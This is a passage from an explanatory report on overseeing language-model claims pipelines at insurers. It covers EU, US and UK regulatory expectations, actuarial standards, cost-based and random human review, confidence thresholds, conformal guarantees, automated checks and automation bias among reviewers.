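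EIOPA wants controls to be proportionate, which for an insurer usually means proportionate to its size and complexity. The Actuarial Association makes a good case that the effect on customers should count too. When a small insurer with 2,000 claims a year wrongly refuses a claimant's treatment, the claimant is harmed as much as a large insurer's customer would be. Size is a better guide for controls on accounting outputs, where the main question is how large the total error could become.

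The association also asks supervisors to be reasonable about reproducibility and long-term storage of data. Reproducibility is a practical problem with language models because their answers vary between runs and the supplier may have withdrawn the old version by the time an auditor asks. Storing each output with its source pages and the model version is usually easier than reproducing the output later.

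After two years, from about August 2027, EIOPA plans to review how supervisors are applying the Opinion. Insurers can probably expect more specific guidance then.

### What US insurance regulators expect

US states regulate insurance separately and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI, a template that each state can issue to the insurers it licenses. The states that have adopted it include Alaska, Arkansas, Connecticut and Delaware, according to the NAIC's status list (2026).

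Under the model bulletin, insurers should keep a written program for the responsible use of AI, with controls that match the risk to consumers. Insurers assess that risk partly by how much people take part in the final decision. An insurer that removes the adjuster from small claims should therefore strengthen its other controls. The bulletin is guidance about existing law, so an unfair refusal of a claim is unlawful whether an adjuster or a language model made the mistake.

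The Connecticut Insurance Department issued its version of the NAIC model bulletin, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024), in February 2024. Day Pitney's *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin* (2024) identifies an annual certification as the main difference from the model. The general duty therefore comes with a date each year on which somebody has to sign. Before signing, that person should at least ask for a list of the company's AI systems, with the latest test results and a record of faults for each.

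The NAIC has also developed a tool to help examiners assess how insurers govern AI. *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that twelve states began testing it in early 2026. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reports that the NAIC is now broadening the pilot. The tool could matter more in daily practice than the bulletin, because a standard set of questions lets examiners compare insurers' answers.

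Connecticut may soon go further by requiring insurers to keep testing their AI and to have mechanisms to halt unauthorized AI actions. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported the proposal on 4 December 2026. Continued testing can catch changes that a supplier makes after launch. It can also shorten the delay in finding a fault, and that delay mattered most in the earlier loss example.

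The requirement to halt *unauthorized* actions would apply to an agent that pays a claim above its limit, and software can block that payment. But all 10,400 wrong payments in the example's bad year could be within the pipeline's limits. If the final text keeps this wording, an insurer could comply and still have no way to stop a pipeline that is making authorized payments of the wrong amount. The insurer should build a stop mechanism that covers these payments as well as unauthorized actions.

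### The review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority

In July 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a review of AI by one of its executive directors, Sheldon Mills. *Financial Services' AI Dangers Highlighted by Regulator's Review* (Seers, 2026) reports that Mills urged the FCA to consider whether to regulate large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, given their influence on consumers' financial decisions. More than a quarter of UK consumers trust such tools for financial advice, and few realize that the protections for regulated advice do not apply.

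The proposal would not directly affect an insurer's claims pipeline, because the insurer is already regulated and is responsible for the systems it uses. The review's other concern is more relevant. Mills warned that financial companies' reliance on a handful of technology providers could create risks across the whole system. If several insurers use the same model to value injuries, a faulty update could bias all their reserves in the same quarter, and each company would see only the effect on its own.

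Mills recommended that the FCA consider the question within three to six months, which would mean by early January 2027. The FCA is not required to act.

### What the actuary's standards require

The strictest of these duties for US insurers may be those that bind individual actuaries. The Actuarial Standards Board sets actuarial standards of practice (ASOPs), and the profession's code of conduct requires actuaries to follow them. *Actuarial Professionalism Considerations for Generative AI* (2024), by the American Academy of Actuaries' committee on professional responsibility, explains how the standards apply to language models, though actuaries are not required to read it.

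The bank regulators left generative AI out of their guidance on models, but the Academy's committee reasons that generative AI is a model, so ASOP 56, the standard on modeling, applies to it. The standard could therefore cover software used by an insurer's actuary even though the guidance doesn't cover the same software for a bank's risk managers.

Under ASOP 56, an actuary must choose a model that reasonably fits its intended purpose, understand its known weaknesses and validate its output. An actuary who relies on a model that others developed must make a reasonable attempt to understand its basics and disclose the extent of that reliance. Requiring a reasonable attempt is realistic for language models, since even their developers can't fully explain a particular output. But the actuary can't use an unvalidated result and answer questions with what the Academy phrases as "Well, that's what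 the model told me!"

ASOP 23 covers data quality. *Actuarial Professionalism Considerations for Generative AI*, as reprinted in the Academy's magazine, *Contingencies*, notes that the standard defines data as numerical, census or classification information. In the injury pipeline, the reserve, severity grade and cause code would therefore count as data, but a written summary of the hospital letter would not. The actuary has to evaluate the quality of the data, look for questionable values, and disclose whether they reviewed the data and, if not, why.

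ASOP 41, which covers communications, requires the actuary to state how far the work relies on other sources, for example by reporting whether anyone checked the data for reasonableness. The Academy suggests that actuaries might also describe what they used AI for, such as summarizing documents or producing inputs for a model. For the reserves, the actuary could usefully disclose that a language model set 100,000 case reserves, that staff compared 400 of them with the files, and how many errors they found. "We used AI with human oversight" would not give the reader enough information to judge the figures.

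The Academy also advises actuaries to validate the output of a generative model each time it produces new data for an actuarial model. An insurer whose pipeline adds reserves every week therefore needs a routine check for each batch. The committee warns against validating one language model with another that may miss the same errors, which fits the evidence on correlated errors.

These standards require an actuary to have good grounds for relying on the case reserves as a whole, but not to approve each one. The actuary uses professional judgment to decide how much testing is enough, and the Academy does not set a number of cases to test or an acceptable error rate.

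### Why the actuary has to know about the pipeline

The $80m shortfall illustrates what can go wrong if the actuary knows the figures but not how the pipeline produced them. Actuaries often estimate the final cost of a group of claims by multiplying the incurred loss so far by a factor from past years. Suppose the insurer has paid $500m, its correct case reserves are $2 billion, and the final cost has usually been 1.2 times the incurred loss. The estimate is

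1.2 × ($500m + $2,000m) = $3,000m

Now a new version of the model sets every case reserve 4% too low. The reserves fall to $1,920m, and the estimate becomes

1.2 × ($500m + $1,920m) = $2,904m

The shortfall has grown from $80m to $96m, because the actuary's method assumes that case reserves are as adequate as they were in the past and therefore scales up the error. Examining the individual figures would not help much, because a reserve of $19,200 looks as reasonable as one of $20,000, so no value is questionable under ASOP 23.

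The actuary could compare the result with an estimate based only on payments, which the new version has not affected. If the final cost is normally six times the amount paid at this stage, that estimate is still $3,000m. The gap is about 3%, which could easily be ordinary variation. An actuary who knows that the claims department changed the model in March will investigate the gap, but otherwise may reasonably ignore it. The claims department should therefore have to tell the actuary about every change to the pipeline before the next valuation.

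### Who owns the outcome

Actuaries broadly agree that responsibility stays with a person. In a bulletin from the Society of Actuaries Research Institute (May 2026), Dave Dillon argues that AI "does not reduce accountability; it concentrates it." Dillon recommends keeping a human in the loop for pricing, reserve analyses and capital results, recording what reviewers checked, and setting rules for when to stop using a tool. These are Dillon's opinions, not the society's policy.

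Unlike case reserves, a reserve analysis is a small number of totals that an actuary produces every quarter, and a person can examine and approve it. The insurer could follow Dillon's advice while its pipeline continued to set the 100,000 case reserves automatically, provided the actuary had evidence about their quality.

Shane Leib, in the same bulletin, explains why that evidence is hard to get from the figures alone. An actuarial error often produces a plausible result, and it may be discovered only in an audit or regulatory review, after it has spread to other reports and decisions. Leib would let AI work freely on low-risk, structured tasks such as formatting change logs, but would use it only to cross-check a person's work when setting assumptions, where correctness depends on context and judgment.

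Leib also argues that review can use up the time that AI saves, citing a 2025 study in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools. Those tools are far out of date, so the figure is a poor guide to how today's tools affect speed. The argument about responsibility doesn't depend on the figure, because the actuary must be able to defend the reserve however quickly the pipeline produced it.

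A third article in the bulletin shows how good results can be weaker evidence than they seem. Hatzesberger and Nonneman had five language models extract solvency ratios, discount rates and insurer financial strength ratings from the annual reports of AXA, Generali and Zurich. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 were right every time, while the smaller GPT-4.1 mini got 66.7% of the ratings tests right, partly because it confused a holding company with its subsidiaries.

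The experiment's 900 extractions were repeated runs on the same three reports, with only 45 distinct correct values. Repetition shows that a model is stable, but provides little information about how it will do on a new report. Even if the 45 values were independent, a perfect score would show with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 6%. An actuary who cited the 900 extractions as proof of accuracy would overstate the evidence, and the researchers still strongly recommend human oversight.

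Some actuaries have doubted whether this oversight will work. Davies, Kinshuck and Paterson (2023) surveyed 104 people and interviewed 37 for *The use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in UK actuarial work*, which was written for the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the body that sets technical standards for UK actuaries. Interviewees worried about fully automating language models but said that human checkers make mistakes too. They also said that few actuaries had the skills to review such work. The research is not FRC policy, and language models were new to most interviewees, but an insurer can still check whether it has enough people who can do the reviewing.

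Holding one person responsible gives them a reason to demand evidence and to refuse to sign without it. This works only if they have time to examine the evidence and can refuse without damaging their career. Otherwise, whoever signs the reserve report reviews the 100,000 claims it covers in name only.

### The documents compared

| Document | Addressed to | Binding? | Covers language models? | Human review |
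|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (2011) | US banks | No, and withdrawn in April 2026 | Written before their use | Effective challenge by people with the right incentives, competence and influence |
| SR 26-2 (2026) | US banks, mainly those above $30 billion | No | No | Effective challenge, with less emphasis on separate departments |
| OCC framework (2026) | OCC examiners | No | Yes | More direct oversight as consequences grow |
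| EIOPA Opinion (2025) | National insurance supervisors in the EU | No, but the laws it interprets are | Yes, outside the AI Act's prohibited and high-risk uses | One of six areas of control |
| NAIC model bulletin (2023) | Insurers in states that adopt it | Guidance on binding state law | Yes | Human involvement affects how strict other controls should be |
| Connecticut proposal (2026) | Insurers in Connecticut | Not yet | Yes, in underwriting and claims | Continuing tests and a way to halt unauthorized actions |
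| Review for the FCA (2026) | The FCA | No | Yes, mainly consumer chatbots | Not its main subject |
| ASOPs 23, 41 and 56 | US actuaries | Yes | Yes, as the Academy reads them | Validation and disclosure, without approval of each output |
| American Academy paper (2024) | US actuaries | No | Yes | No use of results that nobody has validated |
| FRC research (2023) | Readers in the UK profession | No | Yes, in part | Reports interviewees' doubts about human checks |
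| Society of Actuaries bulletin (2026) | Actuaries | No | Yes | Dillon recommends a human in the loop for pricing, reserve analyses and capital |

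## Deciding what a person must review

Data protection law requires a person to take part in some decisions, and professional standards require evidence for some figures. Neither determines which of the injury insurer's 1,900 new claims a week a person should examine. The insurer can first decide how closely people should oversee each task in the pipeline, then pick the individual claims that need human review.

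### Risk questions for each task

Balona's 2024 paper gives actuaries two decision trees for assessing a proposed use of a language model. The first covers whether the model is technically suited to the task. Ordinary software is usually the better choice if the data are mostly numbers in fixed fields and the task needs exact calculation. At the injury insurer, the model should therefore extract the facts, and ordinary code should calculate the reserve from them.

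The second tree has seven questions about risk. Balona's 2025 guide moves bias and privacy into a general assessment of how a company governs language models, and keeps four questions for each task:

- *Is interpretability essential?* An adjuster who refuses a claim must be able to give reasons. An analyst who counts causes of injury does not need a reason for each code.
- *Is some variance in the results acceptable?* A reserve that changes by 2% between runs does little harm, but the same change can move a claim across the $5,000 limit for automatic payment.
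- *Are hostile conditions likely, and will the data change much over time?* Claimants supply many of the documents and gain from a higher payment. Hospitals also redesign their forms.
- *Are the frequency and severity of errors acceptable?* Balona gives more weight to severity, since a spelling mistake matters less than a misread legal requirement.

Balona designed these questions to show whether a language model is viable for a task, so they do not determine how closely people should oversee it. The worked example in the 2024 paper is a model that extracts terms from reinsurance treaties, which are contracts by which an insurer passes on part of its risk. Balona finds minimal risk, partly because the model only restructures existing text for later processing. Fact extraction in the injury pipeline also only restructures existing text for later processing, but every payment and reserve depends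 on it.

The questions also leave out common-cause errors and reversibility. The two pipelines in the earlier example had the same average error rate and the same cost per error, so the answers on frequency and severity would be the same for both, but their worst years cost $1.1m and $20.8m. An insurer should therefore also ask how many outputs one fault could make wrong before somebody notices, and how much of the harm would remain after a correction.

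The table applies all six questions to the injury pipeline. It assumes that the law allows automatic payment. In the EU and the UK, paying injury claims automatically requires explicit consent or another legal ground.

| Output | Human involvement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted facts | Review of a random sample after the fact | One fault can reach every later step |
| Choice between automatic payment and an adjuster | Review of a random sample of claims that no adjuster saw | The choice can vary between runs, and claimants can try to influence it |
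| Case reserve | Human on the loop, plus a human in the loop for the largest reserves | Easy to reverse, but a small bias can affect every claim |
| Small payment of the full amount claimed | Human on the loop, plus a random sample | Overpayments are hard to recover |
| Reduced payment or refusal | Human in the loop | The claimant needs reasons and may suffer lasting harm |
| Cause-of-injury code | No review of individual codes | Errors are minor, and the insurer can rerun the model |

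To apply the fifth row, the pipeline has to detect a reduced payment. If the model reads a physiotherapy bill of $1,440 as $120, the pipeline will pay $120 and record it as payment in full. The pipeline would send this claim to a person if it compared each payment with the amount the claimant asked for, taken from a separate field on the claim form.

### When a review pays for itself

Within a task, the insurer can compare the cost of a review with the loss it is likely to prevent. Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, L the loss if the wrong output takes effect, d the reviewer detection rate (the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer notices) and c the cost of one review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the insurer pays c and still loses p × L × (1 − d) on average, because the reviewer misses some errors. A review is therefore worth its cost when

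p × L × d > c

Suppose 0.5% of outputs are wrong, reviewers notice 70% of the errors, and a fifteen-minute review by an adjuster at $60 an hour costs $15. A review pays for itself if an error would cost more than $15 / (0.005 × 0.7), or about $4,300. If an error can cost the full value of a claim, the insurer should review claims above about $4,300, which is close to its existing limit of $5,000. If an error typically costs half the claim, the limit doubles to about $8,600.

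The 70% is an assumption until the insurer measures it. Reviewers can also make a correct output wrong. If they do this to one correct output in 1,000, and each mistake costs as much as a model error, the $4,300 limit rises to about $6,000.

In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) tested a similar rule on 15 datasets, including ones on card fraud and credit default. They used conventional statistical models and assumed that missing a rare case cost ten times as much as a false alarm. Sending uncertain cases to reviewers saved money only if the reviewers were wrong on fewer than 18% of those cases.

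L should include the claimant's loss. A $2,000 underpayment initially saves the insurer money, so an insurer that counted only its own costs would have little reason to look for underpayments. The law also overrides the rule, so if a person is legally required to review a refusal, the insurer has to pay for the review even when the claim is worth $200.

### Why some reviews must be random

The cost rule treats each claim separately. A typical error in the insurer's example costs $2,000, so a review prevents an expected loss of $7 (0.5% × $2,000 × 70%) and costs $15. Under the rule, nobody would review these claims. A fault that made 10% of them wrong could then continue all year and cost $20m.

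If the insurer knew about the fault, a review would be worthwhile under the rule, because the error probability would be above 10% and the expected saving about $146 per claim. But the insurer cannot know about the fault until somebody checks the claims, so it also needs to review some at random, mainly to learn about the others.

Suppose a fault affects a share f of claims, and a reviewer who checks an affected claim has a chance d of finding a wrong output. The chance of finding at least one wrong output in n random reviews is then 1 − (1 − f × d)^n. The table gives this chance for one week of reviews.

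| Claims affected by the fault | Reviews | Chance of finding it if reviewers notice every error | Chance if they notice 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 96% | 89% |
| 1% | 30 | 26% | 19% |
| 1% | 300 | 95% | 88% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 26% | 19% |

Thirty reviews a week take seven and a half hours and cost $450, which is cheap protection against a fault that would cost $20m. The reviews also find smaller faults eventually. If reviewers catch 70% of the faulty decisions they see, their chance of finding the fault that affects 1% of decisions rises from 19% in one week to about 94% in three months.

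Random sampling is a poor way to find very rare faults. A fault affecting 0.1% of claims costs about $3,800 a week, while 300 reviews cost $4,500 and would probably miss it. But a fault that is rare overall may be common in one group of claims. If it affects 10% of the claims from a hospital that supplies 1% of all claims, 30 random reviews of that hospital's claims would find it with the same 96% probability. The insurer should therefore reserve part of the sample for new document formats, small hospitals and other groups that a general sample would rarely include.

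One wrong output does not prove a common fault. At the ordinary error rate of 0.5%, a weekly sample of 30 will contain at least one scattered error in about one week out of seven, and a sample of 300 in about three weeks out of four. Reviewers need to record what kind of error they found and check similar claims for it. A second misread table from the same hospital is much stronger evidence of a common fault than two unrelated errors.

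### What a confidence score can do

The cost rule used an error probability of 0.5% for every claim, although a clear one-page letter is less risky than 80 pages of bad scans. If a claim's error probability is 5%, a review pays for itself above about $430, but if it is 0.1%, only above about $21,400. Many pipelines use a confidence threshold to try to account for this difference. They score each output, accept those at or above the threshold and escalate the rest.

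A useful score should be calibrated, meaning that about 90% of outputs scored 0.9 are right. It should also discriminate, meaning that right outputs tend to score higher than wrong ones. A model that is right on 99.5% of claims and reports 99.5% confidence on each is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not help anyone decide which claims to open. Developers can fix poor calibration by using test data to rescale the scores, but this leaves the claims in the same order and so cannot fix poor discrimination.

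The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model how sure it is. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this with 11 models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, but 79% of their answers were right. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death and gave the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. For the narrowest range, their average confidence was 34%, but the true probability was about 10%, according to US life tables.

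Those models are now old, and some newer ones do better. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the best calibrated. Five others scored worse than someone who guesses among four answers and reports 25% confidence each time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored by far the worst, although it is from the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same developer, so insurers that choose a small model to save money on high volumes may get less reliable confidence ratings.

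Even a leading model can be badly overconfident on hard tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in mathematics and predict its chance of solving each one. Its average prediction was 62%, but it solved only 9 of the 87 valid problems, or 10%. The predictions were more useful for ranking the problems, since a solved problem had a higher predicted chance than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. Reading a hospital letter is far easier than research mathematics, so the overconfidence on claims is probably smaller. Still, an insurer should use the model's stated confidence only to rank claims until it has compared that confidence with results on its own claims.

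### How much work a threshold can automate

A threshold is useful only if the pipeline can accept a large share of outputs while keeping their error rate low. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, measured this with a small open model that answered 81% of their test questions correctly. They set a target accuracy for the accepted answers and counted how many they could accept using each type of confidence score.

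No threshold on the model's stated confidence reached even 90% accuracy, so this score could not be used to automate any answers. The model gave only eight different scores across 10,705 answers, and each score included both right and wrong answers. A simple classifier that the researchers trained on the model's internal state automated 62% of answers at 95% accuracy. It also made better use of reviewers' time, because 43% of the answers it escalated were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers.

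On six new sets of questions, the share that this classifier could automate at 95% accuracy fell to 21%, even after the researchers chose a new threshold for them. An insurer that rents a model usually cannot see the model's internal state, and classifiers that read only the model's input and output text automated between 9% and 23% of the original questions at the same accuracy. Larger models would probably give better scores, but an insurer should not assume that a threshold that works on typed letters will work on handwritten ones. Alves and Vermeersch also recommend that people review some high-confidence answers, because a threshold alone would never send them for review.

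The most relevant evidence for claims comes from *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), in which Jin, Wang and colleagues at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, used two models to extract fields from invoices and advertising orders. They wanted to approve as many fields as possible with an error rate of at most 10%. Using the models' own confidence signals, they could approve between 0.1% and 7.0% of the fields. Asking a model five times and counting how often its answers matched worked no better than asking for its confidence once, because the model often made the same mistake every time.

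The bank's researchers then built a score from evidence outside the model. It measured how legible the text was, whether the value appeared where similar documents usually have it, whether the value passed checks such as net amount plus tax equalling the gross amount, and whether a second model gave the same value. With this score, the pipeline could clear 49% to 72% of the fields at an error rate of 10%, a large improvement. But that error rate is twenty times the injury insurer's 0.5%, and a stricter target would clear fewer fields.

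Insurers therefore need to set their own thresholds. The claims prototype by Lieberthal and colleagues uses a default threshold of 0.7 to filter out low-quality extractions. They also recommend regularly auditing extractions against expert samples, which would let an insurer check whether 0.7 is strict enough for payments.

The reinsurer Gen Re recommends using a validation dataset to set the score threshold and adding rules for cases where the score may be wrong. For critical illness insurance, these cases include claims with unfamiliar medical terms or contradictory facts, and claims unlike any in the test data. Gen Re says there is no universal standard for the share of outputs that people should review.

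The insurer should also set its limits before it sees the test results. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes choosing a threshold that satisfies both a maximum error rate and the available review capacity, then testing it on data that was not used to choose it. If no threshold satisfies both, the system does not qualify for autonomous processing. This rule is sensible because a team under pressure to launch will otherwise be tempted to relax the threshold until the pipeline passes.

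*READY or Not* (2026) makes the related point that reviewers are part of the system being tested. Results from *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) illustrate how reviewers' performance affects the final error rate. A model answered 1,218 test questions with 89 errors (7.3%). The 80% of answers with the highest confidence contained only 25 of the errors, so escalating the other 20% would send reviewers the remaining 64. If the reviewers caught them all, the final error rate would be 2.1%. If they caught 70%, it would be 3.6%.

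### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal methods choose a threshold that comes with a statistical guarantee. In one common version, the insurer runs the pipeline on claims whose correct answers it knows. It then tries thresholds, starting with the strictest, and at each one calculates an upper bound on the error rate among accepted claims. It stops when the bound exceeds the target and uses the last threshold that passed. The insurer can then say, for example with 90% confidence, that the error rate among accepted claims is below the target.

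The guarantee holds even if the scores are badly calibrated, although poor scores will force the pipeline to escalate more claims. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum. If the model is wrong on a share μ of cases and the target is a lower share α, the pipeline must escalate at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

In the earlier test by Hatzesberger and Nonneman, the model chose the wrong category of cause for 17% of claims. To reach a 5% error rate on the claims it doesn't escalate, a pipeline with that model would have to escalate 12.6% of all claims if its score separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and considerably more otherwise. This calculation takes a minute and can show that a project is not feasible before anyone builds it.

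Low error targets also take a lot of data to verify. By the 3/n rule used earlier, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 0.5% takes about 600 accepted claims with no errors.

The main assumption of conformal methods is that future claims resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Kotte applied thresholds from one dataset to another on which the model's overall error rate was above the target. The accepted answers missed the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. A guarantee calculated in March may therefore no longer hold after the supplier changes the model in April. Conformal methods are useful against ordinary errors but offer little protection against a new common-cause fault, which is another reason to keep the random sample.

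The guarantee is also an average, so a method can meet it and still fail on rare cases. Singh and colleagues used a conformal method that gives each case a set of possible labels, guaranteed to contain the right one 90% of the time. The sets met this target overall, but for cases in the rarer class, such as fraud or equipment failure, they contained the right label only 30.5% of the time on average. Calibrating each class separately raised this to 92.2%, but it also created more work for people, because the share of cases without a single clear label rose from 12.5% to 38.3%.

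At the injury insurer, the rare class might be severe injuries, where errors do the most harm. The insurer could also calibrate by language. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) describes a method that uses a small number of labelled examples to set a separate threshold for each language, so the guarantee holds within each one. Calibrating this way would also show the insurer how many claims in each language go to a person.

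### What the reviewer receives

An escalated claim is of little use to a reviewer if the attached note does not explain the problem. Two researchers at the bank Santander tested this in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026). They gave a language model a written policy and 300 synthetic banking cases, such as credit applications and fraud alerts. The model had to approve, approve with conditions, escalate, defer or decline each case and give its reasons.

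When only the written policy controlled the model, 27% of its deferrals gave a reviewer nothing to act on. A typical deferral said the case needed further review "due to the complexity of the situation", but did not say what information was missing or what would settle the case.

The researchers then moved part of the policy into code. For example, the software deferred any case whose file was less than 15% complete and escalated any case with a warning of insider dealing, regardless of the model's output. It also rejected very short or repetitive reasons. The share of empty deferrals fell to 7.4%.

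The improvement came from the code rather than from better writing by the model. The code decided about a third of the cases and attached a fixed explanation with the exact figure and limit, which the researchers counted as fully informative. About 41% of the deferrals that the model still wrote were empty. The drop from 27% to 7.4% was not statistically significant, because the model deferred few cases under the written policy. When the researchers removed information from the files, the difference was larger and significant (45% against 9%).

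Accuracy rose from 42% to 91% with the coded rules, but this probably overstates their benefit. The researchers defined the correct decisions with rules based on the same risk scores and warnings, so code that applied similar rules had an advantage. The experiment also used only one model, Llama 3.1 70B, which is now old.

An insurer can still apply the main idea with little effort. The software, not the model, should escalate a claim when a required page is missing or the amount is above the limit. For other escalations, the form should have separate fields for the missing fact, the page to check and what would resolve the question. An entry such as "Page 2 of the hospital letter is illegible, so the cost of surgery is unknown; request a new scan" saves the adjuster from reading the whole file to find the problem.

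The researchers scored deferrals with a checklist that gave points for features such as numbers and words like "because". A model could learn to satisfy such a checklist without becoming more helpful. Asking adjusters whether each note helped them would be a better test.

### Checks that can replace a person

Some checks do not need a person and cost almost nothing per claim, so the insurer can run them on all 100,000 claims. They work best on errors that leave a contradiction in the data.

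**Control totals** are independent counts or sums that the pipeline's output must match. If the mailroom logged 1,923 claims and the pipeline recorded 1,919 decisions, four claims are missing. If the total on the bank statement is higher than the total of approved payments, the software may have paid something twice. Reconciling these totals every day reliably finds lost and duplicated records. It does not find an amount that the model misread, because the approved payment and the bank statement will show the same wrong amount.

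**Range limits** stop extreme values, such as a reserve of $2m for a sprained wrist, but a range wide enough to allow genuine claims will not catch a reserve that is 4% too low.

**Recomputation** means a second program, preferably written by different people, calculates the result again from the same facts. It catches wrong formulas and software errors that affect every claim. Some fields allow a similar check on the facts. An international bank account number contains two check digits that depend on the other characters, so a program can detect most misread account numbers. Jin and colleagues included this check in their score. A diagnosis or an accident date has no check digits, so a program has to compare it with another document.

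Machine-checked proofs give the strongest assurance, but only about statements that somebody can write in a formal language. An insurer could have a model write a proof that its payment code never pays more than $5,000 or never pays the same invoice number twice. A small, trusted program then checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. The proof covers every possible input, not just the ones someone tested.

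The hard part is making sure the formal statement means what people intended. Khaitan and colleagues used the proof checker Lean for their mathematical problems. Two of the model's answers were correct only because the problem as written lacked a condition, so they did not solve the intended problem. In one case, the statement allowed a quantity to be zero, which made the equation trivial. A payment rule can have a similar defect, and a proof about Robodebt's software would not have revealed that its rule was unlawful. Someone who understands the policy therefore has to read the formal statement, but the insurer needs this review once per rule instead of once per claim.

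**A second language model** can check things that ordinary software cannot, such as whether a letter says that surgery is planned. Gen Re suggests using a stronger model to check a cheaper one and sending disagreements to a person. Such checks can work well for specific comparisons. Khaitan and colleagues had one model translate the formal statements back into English and another compare the translations with the originals, which caught an omission that would have made one condition meaningless.

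Models share many errors, and a larger model is not always better at a particular task. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, the small model was right on 92.7% of questions and the larger one on 87.5%. In one setting, passing the small model's least certain 10% of answers to the larger model lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 92.9%.

These checks also raise the cost rule's limit for human review. If they remove half of the pipeline's errors, p falls from 0.5% to 0.25% and the limit rises from about $4,300 to $8,600. The remaining errors are likely to be harder for reviewers to notice too. If the detection rate falls to 50%, the limit rises to $12,000. The insurer can then employ fewer reviewers and give them more time for each large or doubtful claim.

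Legally, none of the checks counts as human involvement, so an injury payment that passes all of them is still a fully automated decision.

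## Making human review effective

The rule for choosing which claims to review assumed that reviewers notice 70% of the wrong outputs they see. If they notice only 35%, each review prevents half as much loss, and the claim value above which a review pays for itself doubles, from about $4,300 to about $8,600. Whoever oversees the pipeline therefore needs to know how often reviewers catch errors as well as how often the model makes them. Some of the clearest evidence on detection comes from medicine, where researchers have deliberately given doctors wrong advice.

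### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

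Physicians with unchanged advice scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases. Those with flawed advice scored 73.3% and were right in 76.1% of cases. Three of the flawed-advice group's cases came with sound advice. If the group did as well on those as the other physicians, it was right on only about 62% of the cases with planted errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger still.

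Experience gives reviewers some protection against an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, which were wrong far more often than a usable product's would be.

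Doctors do not always copy a model. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, compared the clinical notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not. The researchers could not tell the two sets apart and concluded that the physicians were not directly adopting the chatbot's text. This is reassuring about everyday use, but it does not show whether the physicians would have caught a mistake.

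An adjuster can find out whether surgery is planned by reading the right page of the hospital letter, whereas the physicians in these experiments had to judge a diagnosis from incomplete signs. Whether an adjuster catches an error in an extracted fact therefore depends mostly on whether they open the letter. An actuary who reviews a model's suggested reserving assumption is in much the same position as the physicians, because no document contains the right answer.

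### When errors are rare

The physicians and radiologists saw errors often, but at the injury insurer only one output in 200 is wrong, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear.

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner used an artificial baggage-screening task to show that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed quadrupled, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports. Trained radiologists and airport security officers are also prone to this. One explanation is that people get used to answering "nothing there" and begin to answer too quickly. The effect extends beyond still images, since drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards become rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

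*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, by contrast, found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

The fourfold increase may not apply to claims, because comparing a payment with a bill is different from looking for a knife in an X-ray. But an adjuster who has approved 199 correct claims in a row has learned that approval is nearly always right, and could easily stop opening the letters. This risk should be greater in the random sample, where 0.5% of outputs are wrong, than among escalated claims, where a much larger share will be wrong. The insurer should measure the detection rate separately for each group.

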